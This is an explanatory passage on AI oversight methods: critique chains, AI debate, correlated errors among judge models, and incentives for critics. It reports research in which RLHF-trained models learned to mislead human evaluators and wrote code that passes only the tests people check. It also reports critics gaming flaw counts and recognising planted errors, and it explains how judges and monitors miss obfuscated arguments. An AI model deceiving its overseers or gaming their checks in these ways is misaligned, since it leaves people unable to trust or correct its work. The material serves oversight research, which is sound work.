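On the school math questions, people's accuracy was 66.29% for answers, 82.50% at C1, 90.62% at C2 and 93.75% at C3. If r is 0, we can use the formula to calculate b from each gain. At C1 the gain is 0.162 and p(1 − p) is 0.223, so 2b − 1 is 0.73 and b is about 0.86. The same calculation gives 0.78 at C2 and 0.68 at C3.

This suggests that disagreements become harder to settle at higher levels, as we would expect if lower levels settle the easy ones. Higher levels would also have fewer disagreements to settle. Under the same assumptions, exactly one text is right on 45% of questions at C1, 29% at C2 and 17% at C3.

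The estimates are very rough. The value of b at C3 depends on how the judges settled about 11 disputes (17% of the 64 questions). One more correct verdict would have raised it to 0.78, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.59.

Setting r to 0 is reasonable for the answers, which people wrote separately, but doubtful for the critiques, because both C1 writers read the same two answers. If b had stayed at 0.86 throughout, correlations of 0.22 between the C1s and 0.49 between the C2s would have produced the same scores. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the later disputes were harder or the critics shared more mistakes.

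People also seem to have sometimes judged correctly when both texts they were given were wrong. If the answers were independent, both would be wrong on about 11% of the questions, so without such recoveries no later level could score above about 89%. The C2s and C3s did. The 64 questions may by chance have had fewer such pairs, but some judges probably worked out the answer themselves, as the guidelines allowed.

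The formula counts these fresh solutions as skill at choosing between texts. If the C1 judges solved 30% of the questions on which neither answer was right, their b would be 0.79 instead of 0.86. This matters for oversight because someone supervising a system beyond their own ability cannot solve the question themselves.

### One model at every level

When one model writes every text, r depends on how much the model's accuracy varies from question to question. Let q be the chance that the model answers a particular question correctly. If q is the same for every question, the mistakes are random and r is 0. If q is always either 0 or 1, two answers to the same question are always both right or both wrong, so r is 1 and extra levels change nothing. In general, r is the variance of q divided by p(1 − p). For example, if q is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, p is 0.6 and r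 is 0.375.

Suppose this model settles each disagreement by solving the question again, so that b equals q. A C1 then raises accuracy from 90% to 97% on the easy half but lowers it from 30% to 22% on the hard half, so overall accuracy falls slightly. A chain like this reinforces the answers the model already tends to give, which lowers accuracy on questions it usually gets wrong.

To correct errors on the hard half, the model has to learn enough from the critiques to raise b above one half on questions it usually gets wrong. Qwen's b of 55.5% is better than it looks, because its fresh answers to the hard questions were right only 22% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the model's answers split most often on questions it gets right about half the time. Still, with that b, a level can add at most 2.8 points.

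In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested self-judgment with a newer model. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, scored them itself and submitted the one with the highest score. On five of seven tests, this did worse than taking the most common of the 12 answers. It did better on only one, by 0.1 points.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Using different models for the two texts should lower r, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could not establish its cause.

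When two models are both wrong but choose different answers, their disagreement can warn a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On a leaderboard with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

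Recent frontier models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, with a margin of error from 0.42 to 0.68.

Under the formula, these figures imply that two such judges would both be wrong on 4.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. An arbiter who settled every disagreement correctly would therefore reach at most 95.2% accuracy, a gain of about 3 points.

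Similarity between the judge and the model it judges also lowers b, because a judge is more likely to accept a mistake it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade other models' answers without an answer key. It passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Judges favored models similar to themselves even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

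Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

Liu's results are more encouraging. He had four models from different companies answer each problem once, without seeing one another's work, and used their most common answer to choose among Qwen3-235B's 12 solutions. On the 2024 AIME, this picked a right solution on 56.7% of problems, the highest score possible with those solutions, compared with 36.7% for Qwen's own most common answer. The test had only 30 problems, but the method also beat Qwen's most common answer on the other six tests, sometimes by very little.

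The panel worked well on the AIME because the models' wrong answers rarely matched. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of the AIME problems, 3% of the GPQA science questions and 14% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Models have more ways to be wrong on free-form math problems than on multiple-choice questions. The panel's accuracy on GPQA was 37%, oddly low for these models, so the set-up may have distorted the science results.

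Pairing a strong model with a weaker, different one can lower r. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and small open models had an average correlation of only 0.07. But a weaker partner makes the arbiter's job harder. If one judge is right 92% of the time and the other 66%, they disagree on about 35% of the pairs, and the strong judge is right in 87% of those disagreements. The arbiter must therefore settle at least 87% of them correctly to do as well as the strong judge alone. A perfect arbiter would reach 96.4%, only about one point more than with two strong judges.

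### When to stop adding levels

Wen and colleagues leave it to future research to study the best number of levels and the diminishing returns from adding more. In their math experiment, each level took the same amount of extra work but brought a smaller gain than the one before, with the third level gaining the least.

An extra level can also lower accuracy, because judges sometimes reject two right texts. Qwen's C1s did this only 1.6% of the time. But as accuracy rises, more pairs contain two right texts and fewer contain a disagreement to settle. If Qwen's C1 rates held everywhere and its inputs were independent, a C1 would lower accuracy once the answers were right more than about 87% of the time.

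Adding a level only when the two texts below it disagree, as breast screening centres do, would take less work. If judges always accept what both texts agree on, skipping the level doesn't change the result. With the math figures and a b of 0.86, a chain ending in a C2 would take about 3 units of work per question on average instead of 5. But this rule would remove the judges' chance to overrule two texts that agree on a wrong answer. Sending a random sample of the agreed answers to someone who has not read the chain would show how often they are wrong.

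Spending the same work on more judges at one level has a limit too. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that a group of n is worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their ten open-weight judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. This measures how much evidence the votes contain, and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. With a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two.

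Whether to add another level of critique or another search for issues depends on which errors remain. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) tested a system that revises AI-written reviews of research papers. Revision cut the rate of serious overcriticism by 7.4 percentage points, while the share of real issues the reviews covered barely changed (−0.3 points). We would expect this from a C2, which judges existing objections.

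Finding missed errors requires checking the work again. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a fresh model session found 15 errors in a draft of the paper itself. After corrections, another session focused on the references found 10 more. The paper calls this a second-level review, but the session was checking the draft, so it was closer to a second C1 than to a C2. The number of remaining errors is unknown, so the example cannot show how many rounds are enough.

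In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that several steps can work better than one. But because every step must succeed, it estimates success rates of only 9% to 52% across four games when the final system is 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. A critique chain tolerates errors better because a later judge can still reverse an earlier mistake.

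A supervisor can choose the depth by measuring b at each level on questions with known answers, and stopping when judges settle disputes no better than they would by answering alone. This takes many questions, because only the disputed ones can be used to estimate b. Estimating a b of 0.7 with a standard error of 5 points takes about 84 disputes. If the texts disagree on 17% of the questions, as the formula implies for C3 in math, the supervisor needs about 500 questions with known answers for that level alone.

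## What if a critic misleads or leaves something out?

A critic can invent a flaw, leave out a real one, or defend a wrong answer persuasively. A higher-level critic has a good chance of catching an invented flaw and some chance of catching a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, but can do little about a flaw that nobody mentions.

### Three failures in the shirt example

Suppose the model correctly answers 100 to the shirt question, and a critic invents a flaw, saying the model should have added 20% of 80 to 80 and answered 96. A C2 judge takes 20% off 100, gets 80 and dismisses the objection. To do this, the judge needs only the question, the answer and the objection.

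If the model answers 96 and the critic again complains only about the missing currency, the critique leaves out a real flaw. A C2 judge who confirms the complaint makes no mistake, but the wrong price goes unchallenged. A C3 judge then reads a correct judgment about the currency, and neither the critique nor the judgments mention which price the 20% refers to. A judge can catch the error only by reading another critic who raises it, or by working out the price, which was the critic's job.

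In the last case, the critic defends 96. It argues that the shop took off 16, since 20% of 80 is 16, and that 96 minus 16 is 80. The sums are right and look like a check of the answer, but the critic wrongly assumes that the discount was 20% of 80. That assumption is in the text, so a C2 judge can find it, but only by comparing it with the wording of the question. A judge who just redoes the sums will side with the critic. A false step is harder to find in a longer defence, which debate researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments.

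Omissions are the hardest to deal with, partly because they have several causes. The critic may not have noticed the flaw, may have noticed it but been unable to explain it, or may have been rewarded in training for staying silent.

### Detecting a flaw and putting it into words

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much a model can detect but leaves out of its critiques. They trained each model to write answers, score answers for flaws and write critiques, so that all three skills drew on the same knowledge.

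To compare a model's skill at detecting flaws with its skill at critiquing them, researchers used each skill to choose between two answers from the same model. For detection, they kept the answer with the better flaw score. For critiques, the model criticised each answer, a person rated how serious the criticism was, and they kept the answer with the less serious criticism. Unhelpful critiques counted as the least serious. If detection picks better answers than critiques do, the model can detect differences in quality that its critiques leave out.

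One way to score the choice is to compare the chosen answer with the first of the two. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because half the time the first answer is already the better one, and choosing it counts as half a win.

Detection beat critiques on summaries, by about the same margin for models of all sizes, and on the logical formulas described earlier. Critiques did better on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap may have shrunk with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was the opposite on the reading questions. Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of critiques catching up with detection, although larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

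The measure can err in both directions. A person checks each critique, so a model can raise an objection it doubts and leave the person to reject it. This favours critiques and may explain some of the cases where they did better. Detection can also succeed without any knowledge of a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler's summaries tend to be poor. Some of the gap on summaries may therefore come from knowledge that would make no sense as a critique.

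These models are long out of date, and they learned only by imitating people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often newer models reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. Each model read two responses, wrote a critique and named the better response. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the critique with a human-written one. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for a small judge trained on verdicts alone.

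Much of this could be guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the preferred response in 82% of cases. A judge that knew the answer in 64% of cases and guessed at random in the rest would also score 82%, and 22% of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. The same calculation for Claude, which scored 80%, gives 24%. The remaining 4 to 10 points could be knowledge missing from the critique, or valid objections that the person happened not to make.

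### Finding more flaws and inventing more

A critic that mentions everything it suspects will miss fewer real problems but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found this with CriticGPT, whose longer critiques covered more real problems but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. These faults were much more common in critiques by models than in critiques by people, who made fewer comments overall.

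They adjusted the balance when the critic wrote its critiques, without retraining it. CriticGPT quotes a passage of code and comments on it. The search procedure forces it to quote further passages, produces 28 samples for each piece of code, and selects the one with the highest value of

reward score + m × number of quoted passages

The reward score comes from a model that predicts which critiques people will rate highly, and m is a number the researchers choose. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With m at 0.1, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. With m at 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of m and usually used one that produced four quoted passages on average.

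The best length for a critique depends on how accurately the judge checks its claims. Suppose a short critique identifies the fatal flaw in 50% of bad solutions and includes two false alarms about every solution, while a long one identifies the flaw in 70% and includes six false alarms. If the judge confirms 95% of the real flaws, they would reject 47.5% of bad solutions for the right reason after short critiques and 66.5% after long ones. A judge who wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms would also reject 4% of good solutions after short critiques and 11% after long ones. If the judge wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms, they would reject 19% of good solutions after short critiques and 47% after long ones.

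So a supervisor with a reliable judge should ask for long critiques and let the judge remove the false alarms. With an unreliable judge, long critiques may do more harm than good.

### Damaging critiques one way at a time

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of different flaws in critiques. A model drafted captions for video clips, trained experts critiqued the drafts, and the model used the critiques to revise its captions. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small Alibaba model that handles video, on the drafts, critiques and revised captions.

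For the comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro introduce flaws into the experts' critiques. Suppose an expert had written that a man in the video wears black, not white. An inaccurate version said that he wears blue, not white. An incomplete version left out a necessary correction. An unhelpful version said only that he does not wear white. If the draft was already right, the inaccurate version added a false complaint.

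The table gives the scores of models trained on each kind of critique. The scores for captions and critiques measure how much their wording overlaps with a reference text. The middle column shows how often, as a percentage, the model could tell the revised caption from the draft, where guessing gives 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Captions | Telling captions apart | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
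| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Unhelpful | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Experts', before review | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Experts', after review | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |

All three kinds of damage made the model worse, and false statements did the most harm. But the inaccurate critiques were also incomplete, because each false statement replaced a correct point. If the two edits were equally common, the 9.5-point difference between inaccurate and incomplete critiques in the middle column roughly measures the extra harm of the false statement.

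The ranking might differ in a critique chain. The model in this study learned from every critique without a judge to screen them. A C2 judge could remove many false points but not restore the missing ones, so omissions might do more harm.

Reviewing the experts' critiques raised the median score from 73.1 to 89.8. The reviewers were the best of the experts, and they used the same workflow to check every critique and revised caption. They could therefore notice omissions as well as false statements, which a judge who reads only the critique cannot do.

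### When a critic's reward is the judge's approval

Suppose a critic is rewarded whenever the top judge accepts its critique. If the judge would accept an accurate critique of the answer 96 50% of the time, and a clever defence of that answer 65% of the time, training will favour the defence. Training favours accurate critiques only if the judge is more likely to accept them than the most convincing false ones. A judge who thinks that adding 20% back undoes a 20% discount will always reward the critic who wrongly defends 96.

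In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that designed the comparative chain, observed a similar effect in models that answer questions. Their model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice, much as a critic defends an answer. They trained two versions with RLHF, one with a reward model that had learned from people's ratings of such arguments and the other with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. They also trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

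They then gave 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering three minutes to judge each answer, and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people approved wrong outputs and how often they misjudged an output, right or wrong.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All outputs misjudged, before → after |
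|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance. The rise in approval of wrong outputs covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so it cannot come from a change in which questions the models got wrong. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

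The flawed reward seems to be the cause. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often. The models were small, though, and judges had only three minutes to check an argument about a passage of several thousand words. With more time, they might have been harder to mislead.

Some of the misleading arguments would be easy for a higher level to catch. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator said the statistics were convincing. A C2 judge could search the passage for the quotations and find them missing. Other arguments quoted the passage accurately but selectively, or contained a subtle mistake about cause and effect. Catching those requires understanding the passage.

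The programs are a more serious warning for critique chains. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on their tests. A critic under the same pressure could learn which points its judge tends to check and get only those points right.

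It may also be hard to detect this behaviour from a model's internal activity. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a method that tries to do this. It had almost perfectly identified wrong programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its code, but it did little better than chance on the model Wen's team trained.

Wang and colleagues report a milder effect of training judges on verdicts alone. Critiques from such a judge contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 from a judge also rewarded for matching human critiques. The first judge relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the second more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable". Bland critiques give a C2 judge very little to check, even though they don't deceive anyone.

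### Rewarding confirmed flaws

One remedy is to use separate critics and reward them for finding flaws instead of for pleasing the judge. A model rewarded for its answers has an incentive not to report their flaws, which a separate critic lacks. But the model that wrote an answer may have the best information about where it took shortcuts, and using a separate critic gives up that information. Separate critics also have an incentive to invent flaws, so they should be rewarded only for flaws that a judge confirms.

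Suppose a critic gains 1 for a confirmed flaw and loses c for a rejected one. If the judge will confirm the flaw with probability p, reporting it pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

With no penalty for flaws the judge doesn't confirm, the critic should report everything. With a penalty of 1, it should report a flaw only if the judge is more likely than not to confirm it, and with a penalty of 3, only if the chance is above 75%. A supervisor can therefore control false alarms by adjusting the penalty. But the chance that the judge will confirm a flaw may differ from the chance that the flaw is real. A critic that finds a real flaw the judge won't understand will learn to leave it out.

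Critics can also exploit the count of confirmed flaws. Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge for the share of a person's objections that it covered, and it learned to produce far too many objections. They switched to a score that also penalised extra objections, but after longer training the judge began repeating the same objection. They then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

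Their final method helped, though less than they report. They give the judge's average accuracy over seven tests as 64.8%, compared with 61.6% for a version that rewarded only verdicts. But the seven scores they list for the final method average 63.4%, so the gain is about 2 points. The reward depends on critiques that people wrote, or on a model that learned from them, so it cannot confirm kinds of flaws people do not recognise.

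### Making silence costly

A critic rewarded for confirmed flaws has little reason to mention a flaw that it thinks the judge might reject. Penalizing the critic for omitted flaws that come to light later could change this. In the video study, experts earned a bonus when reviewers found no errors in their work, and reviewers earned one for correcting real mistakes. The experts could appeal corrections, which discouraged reviewers from inventing errors.

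A penalty for hiding a flaw works only if someone finds the flaw. Suppose auditors re-examine 5% of answers and find 60% of the flaws that the critics left out. A critic that hides a flaw is then penalized 3% of the time, so the penalty has to be more than 33 times what the critic gained by hiding it. A penalty that large also punishes critics that honestly missed the flaw, and may push them to report every faint suspicion. No penalty is large enough if the auditors share the critics' blind spots, because they won't find the flaws.

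### Planted errors

A supervisor who plants errors can tell when a critic leaves one out. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from code in which programmers had planted bugs. The programmers checked that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the code. Critics trained on code without planted bugs did worse.

Supervisors could plant errors at higher levels too. To test a C2 judge, they could insert a false objection to a correct answer, or a plausible defence of a wrong one, and record how often the judge accepts it. They could also delete a valid objection from a C1. If the C2 judge never notices that the objection is missing, the judge is checking only what the critic wrote.

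Planted errors may differ from the errors that models make on their own. The planted bugs in this study were more severe on average than the natural ones, and harder for people to spot. A critic could therefore do well on planted bugs and still miss natural ones.

A capable critic might also learn to recognise planted errors and be thorough only when it sees one. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better, so planting errors may become a weaker safeguard as critics get stronger. People can also only plant errors they understand, so critics go untested on flaws that no supervisor would recognise.

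## How does a critique chain differ from a debate with alternating turns?

In a debate, two AIs argue with each other before a judge. In a critique chain, new writers comment on earlier texts and no one has to defend their own. Both ideas appear in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which describes an AI that answers questions and points out flaws in its answers. People may find those flaws too hard to judge, so the AI would also have to point out flaws in the flaws, and so on. Irving and colleagues see debate as the natural limit of this series.

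### The rules of the game

In the simplest version of debate, two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and chooses the winner, perhaps after being told to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum.

Debate is a way to train AIs, and users of the trained system need only its opening answer. It depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, both debaters do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to test whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

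Two rules of AI debate differ from those of a debating contest. First, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. Second, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win. Many later experiments drop the first rule and assign one debater the wrong answer.

### The shirt in a debate and in a chain

The table shows how both methods handle the question about the shirt that costs 80 after a 20% discount. Both start with the answers 96 and 100.

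| Stage | Debate | Chain ending in a C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Alice answers 96 and Bob answers 100 | One writer answers 96 and another answers 100 |
| First comment | Alice argues that adding 20% to 80 undoes the discount | Critic A backs 100, because 20% off 96 is 76.80 |
| Second comment | Bob replies that 20% off 96 is 76.80 | Critic B, who has not seen A's note, backs 96, because 96 − 16 = 80 and 16 is 20% of 80 |
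| Third comment | Alice replies that the shop took off 16, which is 20% of 80 | None |
| Fourth comment | Bob replies that the discount is 20% of the original price | None |
| Verdict | The judge checks which price the 20% refers to, and Bob wins | The judge reads all four texts, takes 20% off 96 and off 100, and answers 100 |

The misleading argument about the 16 appears in both columns. Bob answers it in the debate, but nobody answers it in the chain because the two critics write separately, so the judge has to notice the flaw without help.

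The chain has the advantage when both opening answers are wrong, because its critics can reject both. A debater who switches to a new answer concedes the debate, so if the opening answers are 96 and 64, the judge has to choose between two wrong answers. Irving and colleagues expect trained debaters to open with the best answer they know, so both are less likely to be wrong on questions they can solve. For other questions, Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that this is justified.

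### What silence means

In a debate, the opponent chooses which claim to examine next and gains most by attacking the weakest, so when a claim goes unchallenged, that is some evidence that it is true. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Each debater can reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can win by revealing it, so if he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right.

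Critics in a chain choose their points independently and gain nothing by finding the most important flaw, so if nobody mentions a point, the judge can't tell whether it matters. Debate's main advantage over a chain is that its reward penalizes debaters for omitting a flaw, without needing auditors to look for omissions afterwards.

A debater who is rewarded for winning has a reason to keep defending a mistake, which a new critic lacks. If the opponent doesn't object to a claim, the judge learns little about whether it is correct unless the opponent could have found a flaw in it. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same model for both debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other cannot refute. But two copies of a model share its blind spots, so debate has the same weakness as self-critique.

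One option is to reward both debaters for honesty, but nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the debaters could agree on a consistent lie and both collect the reward. A critique chain has the same problem if its critics earn rewards for agreeing with one another.

### Why a C3 chain resembles a short debate

The two debaters can also write at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds. Irving and colleagues suggest this to remove any advantage from going first or second. A debate with two opening answers and two such rounds gives the judge six texts, as many as a C3 judge reads. Each writer has seen as many earlier texts as a writer at the same point in the chain. But debaters stay on their own side and compete for the judge's verdict, while each critic in the chain is new and can side with anyone.

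One variant in the 2018 paper removes most of that difference too. A new pair of AIs makes the statements at each step, and the judge decides which of the two did better. This is close to a comparative chain with a zero-sum reward at every level. A new AI has no reason to defend a lie told at an earlier step. But the judge has to rate statements from the middle of the debate, which may be much harder than rating the whole debate. Similarly, an amateur can see who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

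Both methods are meant to explore one issue in depth. Irving and colleagues describe a debate as one path through the tree of all possible arguments, and Wen and colleagues call their chain depth-first. Debate enforces this, because a debater who changes the subject loses. In a chain, though, critic A may write about the discount while critic B writes about the missing currency, which leaves the C2 judge with two issues to follow.

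### What a limited judge can decide

In the complexity analogy, adding statements to a debate lets a limited judge settle a wider class of questions, just as adding levels of critique does. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes.

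A debate can shorten a judge's work, as the example of the 400 shirts shows. Alice claims that the original prices add up to 41,300, and Bob says this is wrong. Alice has to give separate totals for the first 200 shirts and the last 200, and Bob chooses the half he disputes. She then splits that half, and after nine splits in all they disagree about a single shirt. The judge checks nine additions and one price. In a chain, if two critics each report a different total for all 400 shirts, the judge has to add up all the prices.

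This result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and real debaters may fall far short of that. Irving and colleagues tested the idea only on images of handwritten digits. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw just a few pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

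The liar did much better when it did not have to name a digit in advance, and the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Critics in a critique chain have a similar freedom, since they can propose a new answer at any level. This lets a chain recover when both opening answers are wrong, but the debate result suggests it may also help a dishonest critic.

### Writing out every step

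If the honest debater needs unlimited computing power, honesty may win debates only in theory. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, found rules that remove this requirement. The first debater writes out every step of its work, the second names one step as wrong, and a person checks that step. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with T. In their example, an AI drafts a long contract and a person would check only a small, fixed number of sentences.

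In the shirt example, Alice would write out all 400 prices and the running total, and Bob would name shirt 212 as the error. This closely matches the single-error check by Nie and colleagues, in which one critique and one judgment of it decide the case. So the theory gives no reason to add a C3 when the answer contains every step in a form that a person can judge and someone can find the false step.

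But the full version may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, points out that a model may solve a problem in a few steps when a solution people can judge takes many. Suppose the model's solution has 1,000 steps, and a person needs 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one. The full version then has a million steps. If the debaters expand only the disputed step, Alice writes 2,000, but Bob has to know which of the first 1,000 to dispute.

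### Flaws that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could gain an advantage by building a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the mistake is. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

Their simplest illustration is a large number whose factors nobody can find. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot tell which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this kind, so they do not expect this example to defeat a real debate. They worried more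 about the physics debates, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying.

The judge sees almost the same debate whether the long argument is honest or not. One debater says it probably contains no mistake, and the other says it probably does but cannot point to one. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks steps at random must check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough to be wrong only if many steps are wrong.

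Researchers studying debate found that a debater could make a vague claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They fixed this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued, so any inconsistency would show. A critique chain has no similar check, because the judge cannot ask a critic what a sentence meant.

Obfuscated arguments should also affect critique chains. In a single-error check, a critic who cannot name the false step has nothing to report, so the solution passes. In a comparative chain, the critic can argue for the other answer using separate evidence. The C2 judge must then choose between two arguments without knowing where either one fails, as the judge must in Barnes and Christiano's debates.

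A chain has some protection because its writers give their reasoning in full and cannot keep expanding it under questioning. A critic can check every part of a short answer. But this also means a chain cannot examine a small part of an argument that nobody has written out in full, which is what makes debate attractive for long problems.

### Probabilities instead of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the second debater does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller parts until a person judges the last one. If Alice gets the direction right, she earns more the further off Bob's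 estimate is.

Suppose Alice splits a false argument into ten parts and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says 90% is too low for one of them, she will usually be right, but she gains little because Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, his next estimate is off by only about one point. She also gains little from the opening round, which rewards her when Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

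The drawback is that it is harder to win with an honest argument in which every part matters. The claim that the 400 shirts originally cost exactly 41,300 is false if a single price is wrong. Bob can give each price a 99% chance of being right and still deny the total, and Alice gains almost nothing by showing that 99% should have been 100%. She would do better to claim that the shirts cost more than 30,000, which would still be true despite dozens of small mistakes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument stable. They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable.

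So the method will reject a fragile truth rather than accept a well-hidden lie. Many mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense. The theorem's bound on Bob's work also grows quickly with the number of parts Alice splits each claim into, and is about 1,000 times larger for six parts than for three. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

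### Experiments with a hidden text

Early debate experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues (2023) had debaters argue about a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer and is right half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and helped more when the debaters were made more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in consultancy, where judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

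Debate looks better when the judge cannot see the source text, because the debaters can quote evidence from it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly. The judge in a critique chain is usually in the same position, because it has the question and the full answers.

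### People judging debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on topics few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned statements in three turns of at most 100 words each.

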